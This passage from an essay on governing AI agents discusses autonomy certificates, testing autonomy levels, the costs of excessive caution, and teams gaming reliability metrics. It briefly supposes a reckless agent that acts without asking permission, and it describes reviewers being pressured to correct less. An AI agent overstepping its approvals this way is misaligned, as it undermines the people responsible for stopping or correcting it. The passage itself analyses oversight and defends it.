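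Sinch concludes that well-governed companies see failures sooner, according to TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren’t failing less; they’re seeing failures sooner*. Sinch may be right, but these companies may also run more agents, which would make at least one rollback more likely. If each agent has a 20% chance of being rolled back, a company with six agents has a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and one with eight has an 83% chance. To distinguish the explanations, Sinch would need to know how many agents each company ran and how quickly it noticed each failure.

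### Who could certify an agent?

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for agents, which a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company could issue. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run private tests before granting the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate it, though renewal might be quicker after a minor change.

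Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by first giving it tasks without any help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5 on their scale. Otherwise testers repeat the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. This method partly confuses autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues otherwise keep separate. A reckless agent that never asks permission might fail the first round and receive a low level, although in real use it would still act without asking.

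A certificate also can't establish that the buyer can govern the agent, because the issuer doesn't know, for example, whether the shop's owner answers the phone on Sundays. If the issuer's test cases resembled the shop's claims, the certificate could save the shop some reliability testing, but the shop would still have to test its own reviewers and its own procedure for stopping the agent.

A company that issues certificates would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid its fees. A public body could avoid that conflict of interest, but might struggle to keep up with agents whose models change every few months. Utah's pilot is close to a public certificate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state approves companies for one to three years in a "temporary custom regulated environment". This approval covers one product doing one job under specified review, so it is much more informative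 than a general autonomy level would be.

### The cost of holding agents back

Caution costs the shop about $1,000 for every week it reviews small refunds unnecessarily. More testing isn't always worth the money either. Suppose testing another 1,500 claims costs $7,500 and confirms the 3% error rate precisely enough to raise the limit from $50 to $75. If 4,000 claims a year fall between those amounts and average $60, the higher limit saves only about $3,000 a year. The shop should keep the $50 limit and spend the money elsewhere. In medicine, caution can also harm patients, and Zabolotnii accepts that rules which block an action whenever evidence is missing can delay care or deny people a service.

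Gartner warns that strict limits can also push people towards agents that nobody supervises, though its announcement gives no figures for how often this happens. An employee who waits six weeks for permission to summarise documents with an agent may paste them into a personal account, where the company has no logs and cannot stop the agent. The company can reduce the temptation by approving read-only agents within a day or two, with basic limits on data access, and keeping long reviews for agents that can make changes.

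Another objection is that people will work towards the tests. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising an agent's reliability scores without fixing its underlying faults could create false confidence, and that good scores could become an excuse for releasing it too early. If an agent's promotion depends on a low correction rate, the team that wants it promoted benefits when reviewers correct less. Osmani describes a related habit, "autonomy as status", in which teams treat a high level of autonomy as an achievement. The shop can make gaming harder by having someone outside the team choose the test claims and plant the errors, and by giving the team credit for finding reasons to lower a limit.

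The objection that agents are improving rapidly is harder to answer with better tests alone. Even at the pace METR measured up to 2025, the length of task that agents can complete more than triples in a year, so a company that reviews authority annually may spend months restricting an agent that no longer needs it. The company may also have replaced the model several times since the last review, which makes the old evidence out of date. It should review authority whenever the model, the tools or the work changes, and let the agent's owner request a review as soon as new test results justify one.
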